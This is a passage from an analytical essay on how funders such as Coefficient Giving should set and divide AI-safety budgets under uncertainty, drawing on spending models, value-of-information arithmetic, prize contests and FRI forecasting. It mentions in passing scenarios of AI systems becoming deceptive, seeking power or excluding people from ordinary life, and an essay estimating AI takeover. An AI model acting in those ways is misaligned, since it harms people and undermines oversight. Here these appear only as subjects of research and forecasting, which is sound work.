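| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the optimal amount, because less of it is enough to remove most of the removable risk. In 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending should be far higher than it is now, at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about 170 times the philanthropic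 total expected for 2026.

These results look too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $85,000. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective in the model, return only about 40 cents each.

The March 2025 draft seems to mix two units of time. It values a life at 180 years of consumption but compares this with income from a ten-year period, which makes life look ten times as valuable relative to the cost. With this corrected, the results in the first three rows of the table apply to risks ten times as large. The right amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. People who care only about themselves should spend nothing if the risk is below about 2.4%.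 If they also count one future generation, a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP.

The size of the risk therefore matters more than Jones's published results suggest. In the 2022 tournament, both groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 were below the corrected cut-off. But a country that is unsure of the risk can end up well above the cut-off when it averages over the possibilities. If it gives equal credence to a 1% risk and a 20% risk, the corrected model implies spending about 16% of GDP, although a 1% risk alone would justify no spending.

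There is even less evidence for the assumption about effectiveness than for the assumption about risk. Nobody knows what spending a year's GDP ($31 trillion) on AI safety would achieve, and philanthropists are spending only billions. If we count only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in 10 million. That reduction is about two and a half times what the first billion would achieve in Jones's baseline. The best early projects could easily achieve it, but they could also achieve nothing.

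Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that even at a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, their planner is paying for a guaranteed good outcome, which no funder can buy, so their figure is an upper limit on what safety is worth rather than evidence that more spending would produce it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to the assumption, in work like Jones's, that AI systems with the wrong aims would harm people, and argues that economists should first study whether such systems would have an incentive to harm or help.

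### Accepting that most grants will fail

In an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called the funder's approach "hits-based giving". He was willing to support work that had a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough, and he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. If nine out of ten equal grants achieve nothing, the tenth has to do ten times as much good as a safe grant of the same size for the strategy to do as much good as safe giving.

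Coefficient Giving still works this way. It looks for people with strong records and clear goals, but does not require experts to agree that an idea is good, because it thinks requiring consensus filters out unusual ideas. Its grantmakers forecast the odds of success and later check their forecasts. They also look for projects whose worst plausible outcome they could accept.

The funder's record includes some clear successes. It began funding David Baker's protein design laboratory in 2017, when he was struggling to attract steady funding for his machine learning work, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Animal welfare groups it supported won commitments from more than 2,700 companies to stop using cages for hens. Its failures include grants for gene drives (a technology for altering wild mosquitoes), which have not yet saved anyone from malaria. It also paid for pandemic preparedness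 advocacy after Covid-19, but governments never authorised most of the proposed funding.

Coefficient Giving also cites older successes, such as the research behind the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. These come from case studies of philanthropy that worked, so they cannot show how often similar bets fail. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study to find out.

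The first signs of success in AI safety are about people and organisations. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. Berger reports that it now runs several cohorts of around 100 each year, and that by its own count more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. By any ordinary standard the grant succeeded, but only at an early step in the theory of change, because nobody knows whether these researchers have made a catastrophe less likely.

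A hits-based approach also makes it hard to tell a bad strategy from bad luck. A funder who makes 20 independent grants, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 36% chance of no successes. AI safety grants aren't independent, because if advanced AI turns out to be harmless, none of them will have prevented a catastrophe. Karnofsky's answer was to work on several very different causes, so that a total lack of successes would be some evidence that the funder was doing something wrong.

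### Dividing the budget between worldviews

Working on several causes is part of worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget between several worldviews instead of giving all of it to the one with the highest expected value. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality or how to reason when unsure.

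His main example compares people with chickens. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could spare 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at one cent per year. Mosquito nets cost about $100 per year of human life. Somebody who valued the two kinds of year equally would consider the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the nets, while somebody who gave hens no moral weight would consider the campaigns worthless. A funder who maximised expected value would probably put everything into one cause.

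Karnofsky gave several reasons for a funder not to put all its money behind the worldview it thinks best. One is diminishing returns. If ten times the money does only twice the good, spreading it over ten worldviews can do more good than giving it all to the best one, even if that one is five times as good as each of the others. He also imagined people with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' priorities. Another reason is that a funder with staff in many fields can move money quickly if it changes its mind.

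In 2018, Open Philanthropy said it might divide its money into separate "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants, and consider three things when deciding their sizes.

- **Credence.** A worldview gets more money if staff find it more plausible.
- **Value at stake.** Suppose staff give worldview A 80% credence and worldview B 20%, but B's best grants would be 1,000 times as good if B were right. Going by credence alone, B gets a fifth of the money. Going by expected value, it gets everything. Open Philanthropy expected to settle somewhere in between.
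- **Deals.** People focused on the long-term future and people focused on the present might agree that the first group gets more if the risk of civilisational collapse within 100 years turns out to be above some level, and the second group gets more if it is below another.

The last of these would tie the budget directly to the size of the risk, but Open Philanthropy left both levels as the placeholders X and Y. It estimated that at least half of its money would probably go to improving the long-term future, and around 10% to straightforward charity, meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic claims. Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

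One reason for using buckets is that there may be no common unit for comparing worldviews, and the same beliefs can support opposite decisions depending on the unit. Suppose a funder gives 10% credence to the view that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person, and 90% to the view that chickens don't matter. If the funder measures value in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person on average. If the funder measures it in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an unlimited number on the second, so the average is unlimited and chickens hardly count.

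In 2016, Karnofsky wasn't sure how much sense it made to compare worldviews by expected value, but he still put the expected-value argument for diversifying first. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, instead calls the lack of a common unit for comparing worldviews the most compelling reason to diversify. Coefficient Giving now uses four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It divides money according to how credible it finds each one, says it has no precise formula, and accepts that it will not do the most good possible by any single standard.

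Worldview diversification is a reasonable way to handle disagreements about values, but it helps much less with disagreements about AI risk, which are mostly about facts. Estimates of 1% and 20% are in the same unit, so a funder can average them. Worldview diversification can explain why Coefficient Giving pays for both mosquito nets and AI safety, but it doesn't determine how much the AI budget should change if the risk is 1% instead of 20%, or how to divide that budget between alignment research and policy. Open Philanthropy had no comparable formal divisions inside its main areas, for instance between short and long timelines.

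In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Open Philanthropy prioritized developing a "worldview investigations" function to examine the debatable views behind its choice of causes and invite criticism of them. By 2025, several of the staff who knew most about big-picture AI questions had left, including Joseph Carlsmith. Berger thinks outside groups can do this research well, and he sees a growing need for staff who can turn it into a plan for making grants.

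### Choosing what does tolerably well in every case

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making for long-term problems under deep uncertainty, such as water planning. Analysts test each option under many models of the future and look for one that performs tolerably in all of them, rather than the one with the best average result.

One way to do this is to compare regrets. The regret of an option is how much worse it does than the best option available in the same future. Suppose a funder can spend the same sum on one of three programmes, with these invented scores for the good each would do:

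| Programme | Danger comes soon | Danger comes later | Little danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work on today's AI systems | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Long-term academic research | 10 | 80 | 5 |
| Training and measurement | 60 | 60 | 10 |

If danger comes later, a funder who chose urgent work will have achieved 20 when 80 was possible. The difference, 60, is the largest regret that urgent work can cause. Academic research can cause a regret of up to 90, if danger comes soon. Training and measurement can cause at most 40, so a funder who wants to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible should choose that option.

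A funder who maximises expected value needs probabilities. If danger soon has a 60% chance and the other two futures have 20% each, urgent work scores 64 on average and training and measurement scores 50. If the other two futures are equally likely, urgent work scores higher whenever danger soon has a chance above about 38%. A funder who has no idea whether the chance is 20% or 60% could reasonably prefer the robust choice.

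But the robust choice depends heavily on which futures the funder includes. If the funder adds a fourth, in which most trainees go on to make AI systems more powerful, the training programme scores −70 and the other two score zero. The largest regret for training and measurement is now 70, so urgent work becomes the robust choice with 60. The result is the same whether the fourth future has a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance. To leave it out, the funder has to decide that it is too unlikely to matter, which is again a judgement about probability.

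Berger similarly says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for AI, and that it spreads its funding across different approaches and supports work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". This is a sensible way to choose between AI safety programmes, but it can't by itself justify spending on AI safety rather than malaria, because bed nets do good even in a future where AI is harmless.

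### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Expected-value calculations can give strange results when the stakes are vast. In the 2018 update, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that he would eventually value preventing extinction at a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today, because of all the people who might live in the future. Multiplying a trillion by 10% makes extinction 100 billion times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. A grant that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth more than saving 800 million people. On this reasoning, a funder would choose almost any project that claims to reduce the risk of extinction over almost any project that doesn't.

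Most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe aren't tiny, as people often reply, but the chance that one grant makes the difference usually is. The sceptic in the invented example put that chance at 9 in 10 million. A better reply is that small contributions add up. If a thousand grants together lower the risk by one percentage point, they lower it by an average of 1 in 100,000 each, and a funder who rejected each one as too small would reject them all.

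Funders can also leave out the trillion figure. Karnofsky suggested that a person focused on the near term might cap the value of future generations at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. Dividing the budget into a bucket for each worldview also helps, because money stays in its bucket however high the stakes are under another worldview. The cap and the bucket sizes are somewhat arbitrary, but they keep funders from committing the whole budget on the basis of one speculative number.

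The clearest test of a grant is to count only its benefits to people alive today, as in the comparison with mosquito nets. If the grant still looks good, the objection about tiny probabilities of vast future value has little force against it. If it looks good only when the funder counts future generations, the funder is relying on a contested ethical view as well as an estimate of the risk.

### When nobody knows whether a grant helps or harms

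Philosophers call it cluelessness when people cannot tell whether an action will do more good or harm in the long run. AI safety has many such cases. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI may have made the company more careful or helped start an AI race. MATS graduates make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some large AI companies, where their work could prevent accidents or make dangerous products easier to sell.

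The same doubt applies to slowing AI. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might be safer, because humanity would spend less time advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to pay for enough protection. If they are right, a governance grant that delayed AI by five years could raise the total risk.

Suppose a grant has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if the grant were certain to help. If the chances are reversed, the grant is harmful on average. Few people could justify an estimate of 55% rather than 45% for the chance that a policy campaign will lower the risk in the long term.

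Defenders of expected value reply that unknown effects cancel out, since an unforeseen harm is no more likely than an unforeseen benefit. This works for effects that nobody can predict at all, such as how a grant changes the weather a century from now, but not for the OpenAI grant, where people can give specific reasons to expect harm or benefit and have no agreed way to weigh them.

Doing nothing also has unknown effects, as does buying mosquito nets, which changes who lives, where they work and what their grandchildren do. Not knowing the long-run effects of a grant therefore doesn't justify keeping the money, though it does give funders a reason to prefer grants where harm would show up early and they could stop paying.

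Waiting also has downsides. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she wished her organisation had moved faster on lead poisoning. It identified the problem in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it chose to wait for more data, and children suffered irreversible harm in the meantime. Lead is an easier case than AI, because everybody already knew it was harmful. For AI, the harm from waiting depends on the same disputed estimates as the benefit of acting.

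### Should a small donor diversify?

Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Coefficient Giving also thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area.

The argument is about marginal returns, the good done by the next dollar. A donor with $5,000 adds less than 0.0003% to the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026, so the donor's last dollar does practically as much good as the first. If one charity does 11 units of good per dollar and another does 10, giving everything to the first produces 55,000 units, while splitting the money equally produces 52,500. Unlike an investor, the donor has no reason to insure against a bad result, because other donors will fund the second charity whatever happens to the first.

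Two things weaken this argument. First, whether a donor is small depends on the project as well as the field. A donor with $100,000 is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving but could fill the budget gap of a two-person research group, after which the next dollar to that group would do much less. Second, thousands of donors who read the same advice may all choose the same charity, together acting like one large funder who has failed to diversify. A donor who can see that a charity has already raised what it needs should give to the next one on the list.

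## When is a better estimate worth paying for?

A funder who doesn't know how large the risk is can spend part of the budget finding out, by commissioning a report, hiring forecasters or offering a prize for the best argument. That money can't pay for safety research or mosquito nets, so the answer has to improve the remaining grants by more than it costs. Sometimes it can't, because the funder would make the same grants whatever the answer was. The two grantmakers in the invented example put the risk from hidden abilities at 1% and 0.01%, but both would have funded the $2 million test, so neither should have paid to learn which of them was right.

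### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Decision analysts have used the idea since at least the 1960s, and some call it clairvoyance, as in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013). If a funder could learn the risk exactly, the knowledge would be worth

E[max V(d, p)] − max E[V(d, p)]

Here p is the risk, d is the decision, and V(d, p) is the good that the decision does if the risk is p. E means the expected value over all possible values of p, and max means choosing the best decision. In the first term the funder learns p before deciding, while in the second the funder decides without knowing it.

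A real study produces a result, s, that may be wrong. Its value is

Σ P(s) × max E[V(d, p) | s] − max E[V(d, p)]

The funder works out what the best decision would achieve after each possible result, weights each value by the chance of getting that result, and subtracts what the best decision would achieve without the study. The answer can't be negative, because a funder can always ignore a useless study. It can be zero, if the funder would make the same decision whatever the result. Both formulas assume that the funder responds to the result in the best possible way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds this assumption into its definition, the largest reduction in expected loss that a piece of information makes possible. A funder who overreacts to a weak study can end up worse off than one who never read it.

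### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $100 million and must give all of it either to AI safety or to the best alternative. Safety does 100p units of good, where p is the risk of catastrophe, and the alternative does 5 units. The funder thinks the risk is either 1% or 20%, with equal chance, so safety does either 1 unit or 20:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5

Without more information, the funder should choose safety. A funder who knew the risk would choose safety if it was 20% and the alternative if it was 1%:

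0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 2 units. Without it, the funder would have to spend about another $19 million to do that much good, at 10.5 units per $100 million. If the funder has to buy the knowledge out of the original $100 million, it should pay at most $16 million, because the remaining $84 million would then do 10.5 units, the same as the full $100 million would do without the knowledge.

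Suppose the funder can only buy a study that is right 70% of the time, whichever estimate is true. If the study points to 1%, there is still a 30% chance that the risk is 20%, and safety is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 units. That is more than 5, so the funder would choose safety after either result, and the study is worth nothing.

A study that is right 90% of the time can change the decision. After a low result, safety is worth only 2.9 units, so the funder should switch to the alternative, which is worth 5. After a high result, safety is worth 18.1. The expected value with the study is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 18.1 = 11.55 units, which is 1.05 more than without it, so the study is worth about $10 million. For a study with accuracy a, safety is worth 20 − 19a after a low result. This equals 5 when a is about 79%. A less accurate study would not change the decision, so it is worthless to this funder.

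The value of a study also depends on how good the alternative is. Perfect knowledge of the risk would be worth nothing if the alternative did 1 unit of good or less, because the funder would choose safety at either level of risk, or if it did 20 or more, because the funder would never choose safety. It is worth most, 4.75 units, when the alternative does 10.5 units and the funder has no reason to prefer either option.

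Real funders rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, because the first dollars given to a cause usually do more good than later ones. One simple way to model this is to suppose that every doubling of the money for a cause adds the same amount of good:

good done = 100p × ln(safety money) + 5 × ln(other money)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The best share for safety is then 100p ÷ (100p + 5), using the average value of p. Before any study, this is 10.5 ÷ 15.5, or 68%. A study that is right 70% of the time now changes safety's share to 74% after a high result or 57% after a low one. The last two columns of the table give the most the funder should pay for each study out of the $100 million.

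| How often the study is right | Safety's share after a high result | Safety's share after a low result | Highest price if the funder splits the money | Highest price if the choice is all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 57% | $1.5 million | $0 |
| 80% | 76% | 49% | $3.6 million | $0.9 million |
| 90% | 78% | 37% | $6.9 million | $9.1 million |
| 100% | 80% | 17% | $12.9 million | $16 million |

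Even a very weak study is worth a little to a funder who splits the money. One that is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, is worth about $90,000. Very accurate studies are worth less to this funder than to one facing an all-or-nothing choice, because splitting the money already rules out the worst mistake, which is putting all of it into the wrong option.

A study is worth more to a funder with a larger budget, but it costs the same. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth about $69 million to a funder who splits $1 billion in this way, and about $350 to a donor with $5,000. Large funders therefore have a reason to buy research and publish it, and small donors have a reason to read it.

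Nobody knows how to produce a study of AI risk that is right 90% of the time. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months without settling which group was right, and events up to 2030 will do little to settle it. Funders therefore have to decide how much to pay for evidence that is probably weak.

### The Future Fund's prize

Few funders have published the estimates that would change their giving. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did so on 23 September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved the fund's estimates past stated thresholds, and $1.5 million for still larger changes. It defined AGI roughly as FRI did, with a limit of $25 an hour on the cost of any job.

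| Question | Estimate in 2022 | Limits for $500,000 | Limits for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% only | None |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and he described them as odds at which he was willing to bet either way. Beckstead and colleagues thought it quite possible that the fund's interest in AI was a mistake, that it should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how the fund gave away hundreds of millions of dollars.

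Moderate evidence was enough to reach the smaller limits. By Bayes' rule, moving from 15% to 35% takes evidence about three times as likely to appear if AGI would lead to catastrophe as if it wouldn't. Moving down to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if it wouldn't. The difference between moving up and moving down was larger for the largest prize. Going below 3% required evidence about six times as likely if AGI wouldn't lead to catastrophe, while going above 75% required evidence about 17 times as likely if it would.

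Beckstead could not consistently have expected to pay very often for entries that raised his estimate to the upper limit. Before he read the entries, his 15% had to equal the average of the estimates he might hold afterwards, so he could give at most a 43% chance to ending up at 35% or higher, and at most a 20% chance to ending up at 75% or higher. If he had thought either outcome more likely than that, his estimate should already have been above 15%.

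The prizes were small compared with the money at stake. If an essay redirected $200 million, a $500,000 prize would be worth paying as long as the redirected money did at least 0.25% more good than before. The fund would pay the large prizes only if an essay succeeded, so the entrants took most of the risk. However, it guaranteed at least six smaller awards, worth $195,000 in total, for the most useful entries.

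In the worked example, the 90% study is worth buying even though half the time it just confirms the original choice. The Future Fund's largest prizes, however, paid nothing for confirmation, which encouraged people to argue against whatever the judges already believed. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged this problem and offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on a question, even if it left the estimates unchanged. They also planned to have superforecasters review some entries separately, in case entrants doubted that the fund's staff would admit to having spent tens of millions of dollars on a mistake.

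Readers of the announcement doubted that the prize would attract the best objections. One of them, Habryka, had started writing an argument for a higher risk but could not tell whether it would address what Beckstead was most unsure about. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of the reports behind such estimates. Two of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth thought such growth far less likely than he did, yet Karnofsky had come away more confident in his broader view. Davidson replied that he had answered each review and that the reviewers' comments were more positive overall. Even so, an expert who had seen earlier criticism change little had less reason to spend weeks on a new critique.

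Another reader objected that the prize covered only the probabilities. Somebody might accept Beckstead's figures but think that no grant could do much about the danger. The value-of-information formula supports this objection. Suppose the funder in the worked example knows that the risk is 10.5%, but doesn't know whether $100 million of safety work will do 10.5 units of good or only 2.1. If the two are equally likely, safety work is worth 6.3 units on average, and knowing which is true would raise the expected result to 7.75. The funder should pay up to $18.7 million to find out, compared with $16 million to learn the risk itself. Research on whether grants work can therefore be worth as much as research on the size of the danger.

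The Future Fund never found out whether the prize would work, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead told entrants that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and suggested they send their work to Open Philanthropy instead.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

On 21 November 2022, Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy was preparing its own contest and wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. The prizes were much smaller, totalling $225,000 for six essays. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) hoped the prizes would at least bring out work that people had begun for the Future Fund.

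Entrants in Open Philanthropy's essay contest could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) told judges to give two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. An essay could also succeed by changing how a judge spread probability over the possibilities, or by identifying what researchers should study next.

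The judges' starting estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The Future Fund had said its giving would change at 10% or 45% on the first question, and at 7% or 35% on the second. The judges' estimates spanned both ranges, so by the Future Fund's standard, people inside Open Philanthropy already disagreed enough to justify quite different grants. Its managers could have learned something useful, at little cost, by asking which grants the judges at 5% and 50% would each have made.

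The contest received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these winners:

| Prize | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training |
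| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are unlikely to become deceptive by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI takeover based on comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI systems that imitate people are probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about the inputs to AI risk estimates |

Schukraft separately awarded FRI $75,000 for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, which he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The judges gave prizes to some essays for arguing clearly, even though they rejected the conclusions.

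When a reader asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as collectively moving the judges' views "a ton". He was speaking only about the staff who had served as judges, and he warned against treating the organisation as having a single view. He did not publish the judges' estimates from before and after the contest, so outsiders can't tell how much they changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained that readers also couldn't tell which arguments the judges had found useful, and he expected most of the effort to be wasted.

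The essays may have been too weak to move the judges much. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets, and other readers thought it obvious that investors weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders, another entrant, replied that this was still some evidence, because people with a lot of money at stake either had good reason to doubt AGI or were badly wrong. Readers also argued over Bates's use of a geometric mean of odds to combine survey answers, which gave a lower result than an ordinary average. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean because of its record in forecasting, but thought Bates had made a worse mistake by treating the steps towards catastrophe as independent.

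The judges may also have known most of the arguments already, or have been too attached to their views. We would expect small changes in all of these cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. If the strongest critics had competed and failed to move the judges, that would have been modest evidence for the judges' views, but many of those critics probably never entered. Miles Brundage had warned that the earlier prize's style and reading list would put off people outside the community already worried about AI.

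Sanders noted with some disappointment that five of the six winning essays were about the risk rather than when AGI would arrive. His own entry, listed on EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, argued that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%. It won nothing from Open Philanthropy, though the Future Fund would have paid $1.5 million for it if it had persuaded Beckstead.

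The $225,000 contest could have paid for itself by moving the judges' estimates of the risk by about one percentage point, as long as the grants changed too and judging took little time. The $225,000 was about 0.13% of the $168 million that the funder gave to AI safety in 2024. In the worked example with a split budget, a study that is right only about 56% of the time is worth 0.13% of the money. Such a study would move the funder's average estimate of the risk from 10.5% to either 11.6% or 9.4%.

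There is no public evidence that the contest changed the grants. Most of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less, but the funder's giving to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The rapid progress of AI could easily explain that increase, and it probably affected the staff more than any essay. A future contest could record each judge's estimate before and after, and list the grants that the difference affected.

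### Choosing which questions to ask

Entrants in essay contests have to guess what would change a funder's mind, whereas FRI asked people directly. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the interviews, of about an hour each, that FRI held with 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023, with support from Open Philanthropy. The interviewers asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then asked what else might happen later along the same path. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events with an estimate of the final risk at the end of each branch.

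FRI turned the interviews into 75 questions that somebody could eventually answer yes or no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and FRI used their answers and other quick judgements to choose 13 questions for closer study. For each, the forecasters estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did.

FRI scored the questions by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. Uncertainty here has an exact measure, called entropy, which for an event with probability x is

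H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is zero when x is 0% or 100%, and highest, at one bit, when x is 50%. The value of a question is then

H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

In this formula, p is the forecaster's current estimate of the risk, q is the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates after a yes and after a no. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) write the formula this way and show that it equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far each answer would shift the estimate. FRI used that version and divided the result by H(p) to get the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

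For example, one superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing their money or stopping them voting. If that happened, the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% to keep the probability-weighted average at 0.1%. The entropy is 0.0114 bits now and would average 0.0085 bits once the answer was known, a fall of 25%. The question scores well even though the event is very unlikely, because the cases where it happens account for half of the extinction risk this person sees.

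The table gives the average scores for some of the best questions. On average, the superforecasters estimated the risk at about 0.25% and the experts estimated it at about 17%.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by accident, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
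| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both very capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

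These scores come from only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts per question. The superforecaster who scored the 2030 question at 25% raised that group's average to 3.6%; the other seven averaged about 0.5%. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, FRI found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. When choosing the 13 questions, FRI staff and collaborators tried to predict which ones the experts would find informative, but a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the rankings came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

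The comparison with popular questions on forecasting websites is somewhat stronger evidence that the interviews helped. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. A popular question about whether language models would beat people at chess scored almost zero. The websites' questions were not meant to inform estimates of extinction risk, so this comparison is with ordinary practice rather than a rival method.

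A larger problem for funders is that the most informative questions resolve late. The experts expected questions about 2040 to 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, but questions about 2030 to remove only 0.6%. Grantmakers deciding next year's budget can't wait until 2070 to learn whether anyone has built an aligned AGI. They can forecast the answer now, but a forecast contains less information than the event. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten of the questions open to the public, with an end date of 2100.

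Forecasters would learn more from several answers together than from one. FRI asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four high-scoring events: the million accidental deaths, the exclusion of people from ordinary life, the power-seeking system and the cheap pathogens. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

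The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and possibly using language models to write or filter the questions. With a grant from Coefficient Giving, Dai and colleagues tested how well eight models could write such questions. Each model proposed intermediate questions for 293 topics on Polymarket, a betting site, and the researchers measured how far the market's odds moved when the answers came out. More capable models did better, but the three strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, and the weaker ones could not be distinguished from it. These topics had active betting markets and answers within months, so finding good questions about extinction is probably harder.

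### What the scores leave out

FRI's score measures how much uncertainty an answer would remove, but not how much good it would do. The 70% study in the worked example would remove about 12% of the funder's uncertainty about which estimate is right, a larger share than the superforecasters gave any of FRI's questions. Yet the study has no value if the funder has to choose all or nothing. A question with a much lower score could be valuable to a funder whose estimate is just above the level at which it would stop giving. To judge that value, funders would need to weight each possible answer by the difference it would make to their grants, which FRI did not ask its participants to do.

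The scores also depend on people's predictions of how much particular events would change their estimates. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their overall estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the questions about 2030 was due to be resolved yet. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have changed their minds. These changes were larger than most of the changes people had predicted for particular events.

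A finding can help or harm people other than the funder who paid for it. If ten funders read a published study and improve their grants, the study is worth more than its benefit to the one who paid. Publication can also help people build dangerous systems, and the Future Fund refused to reward any analysis if it thought publishing it would do more harm than good. Research takes time as well as money, and a delay does more harm if dangerous AI is close.

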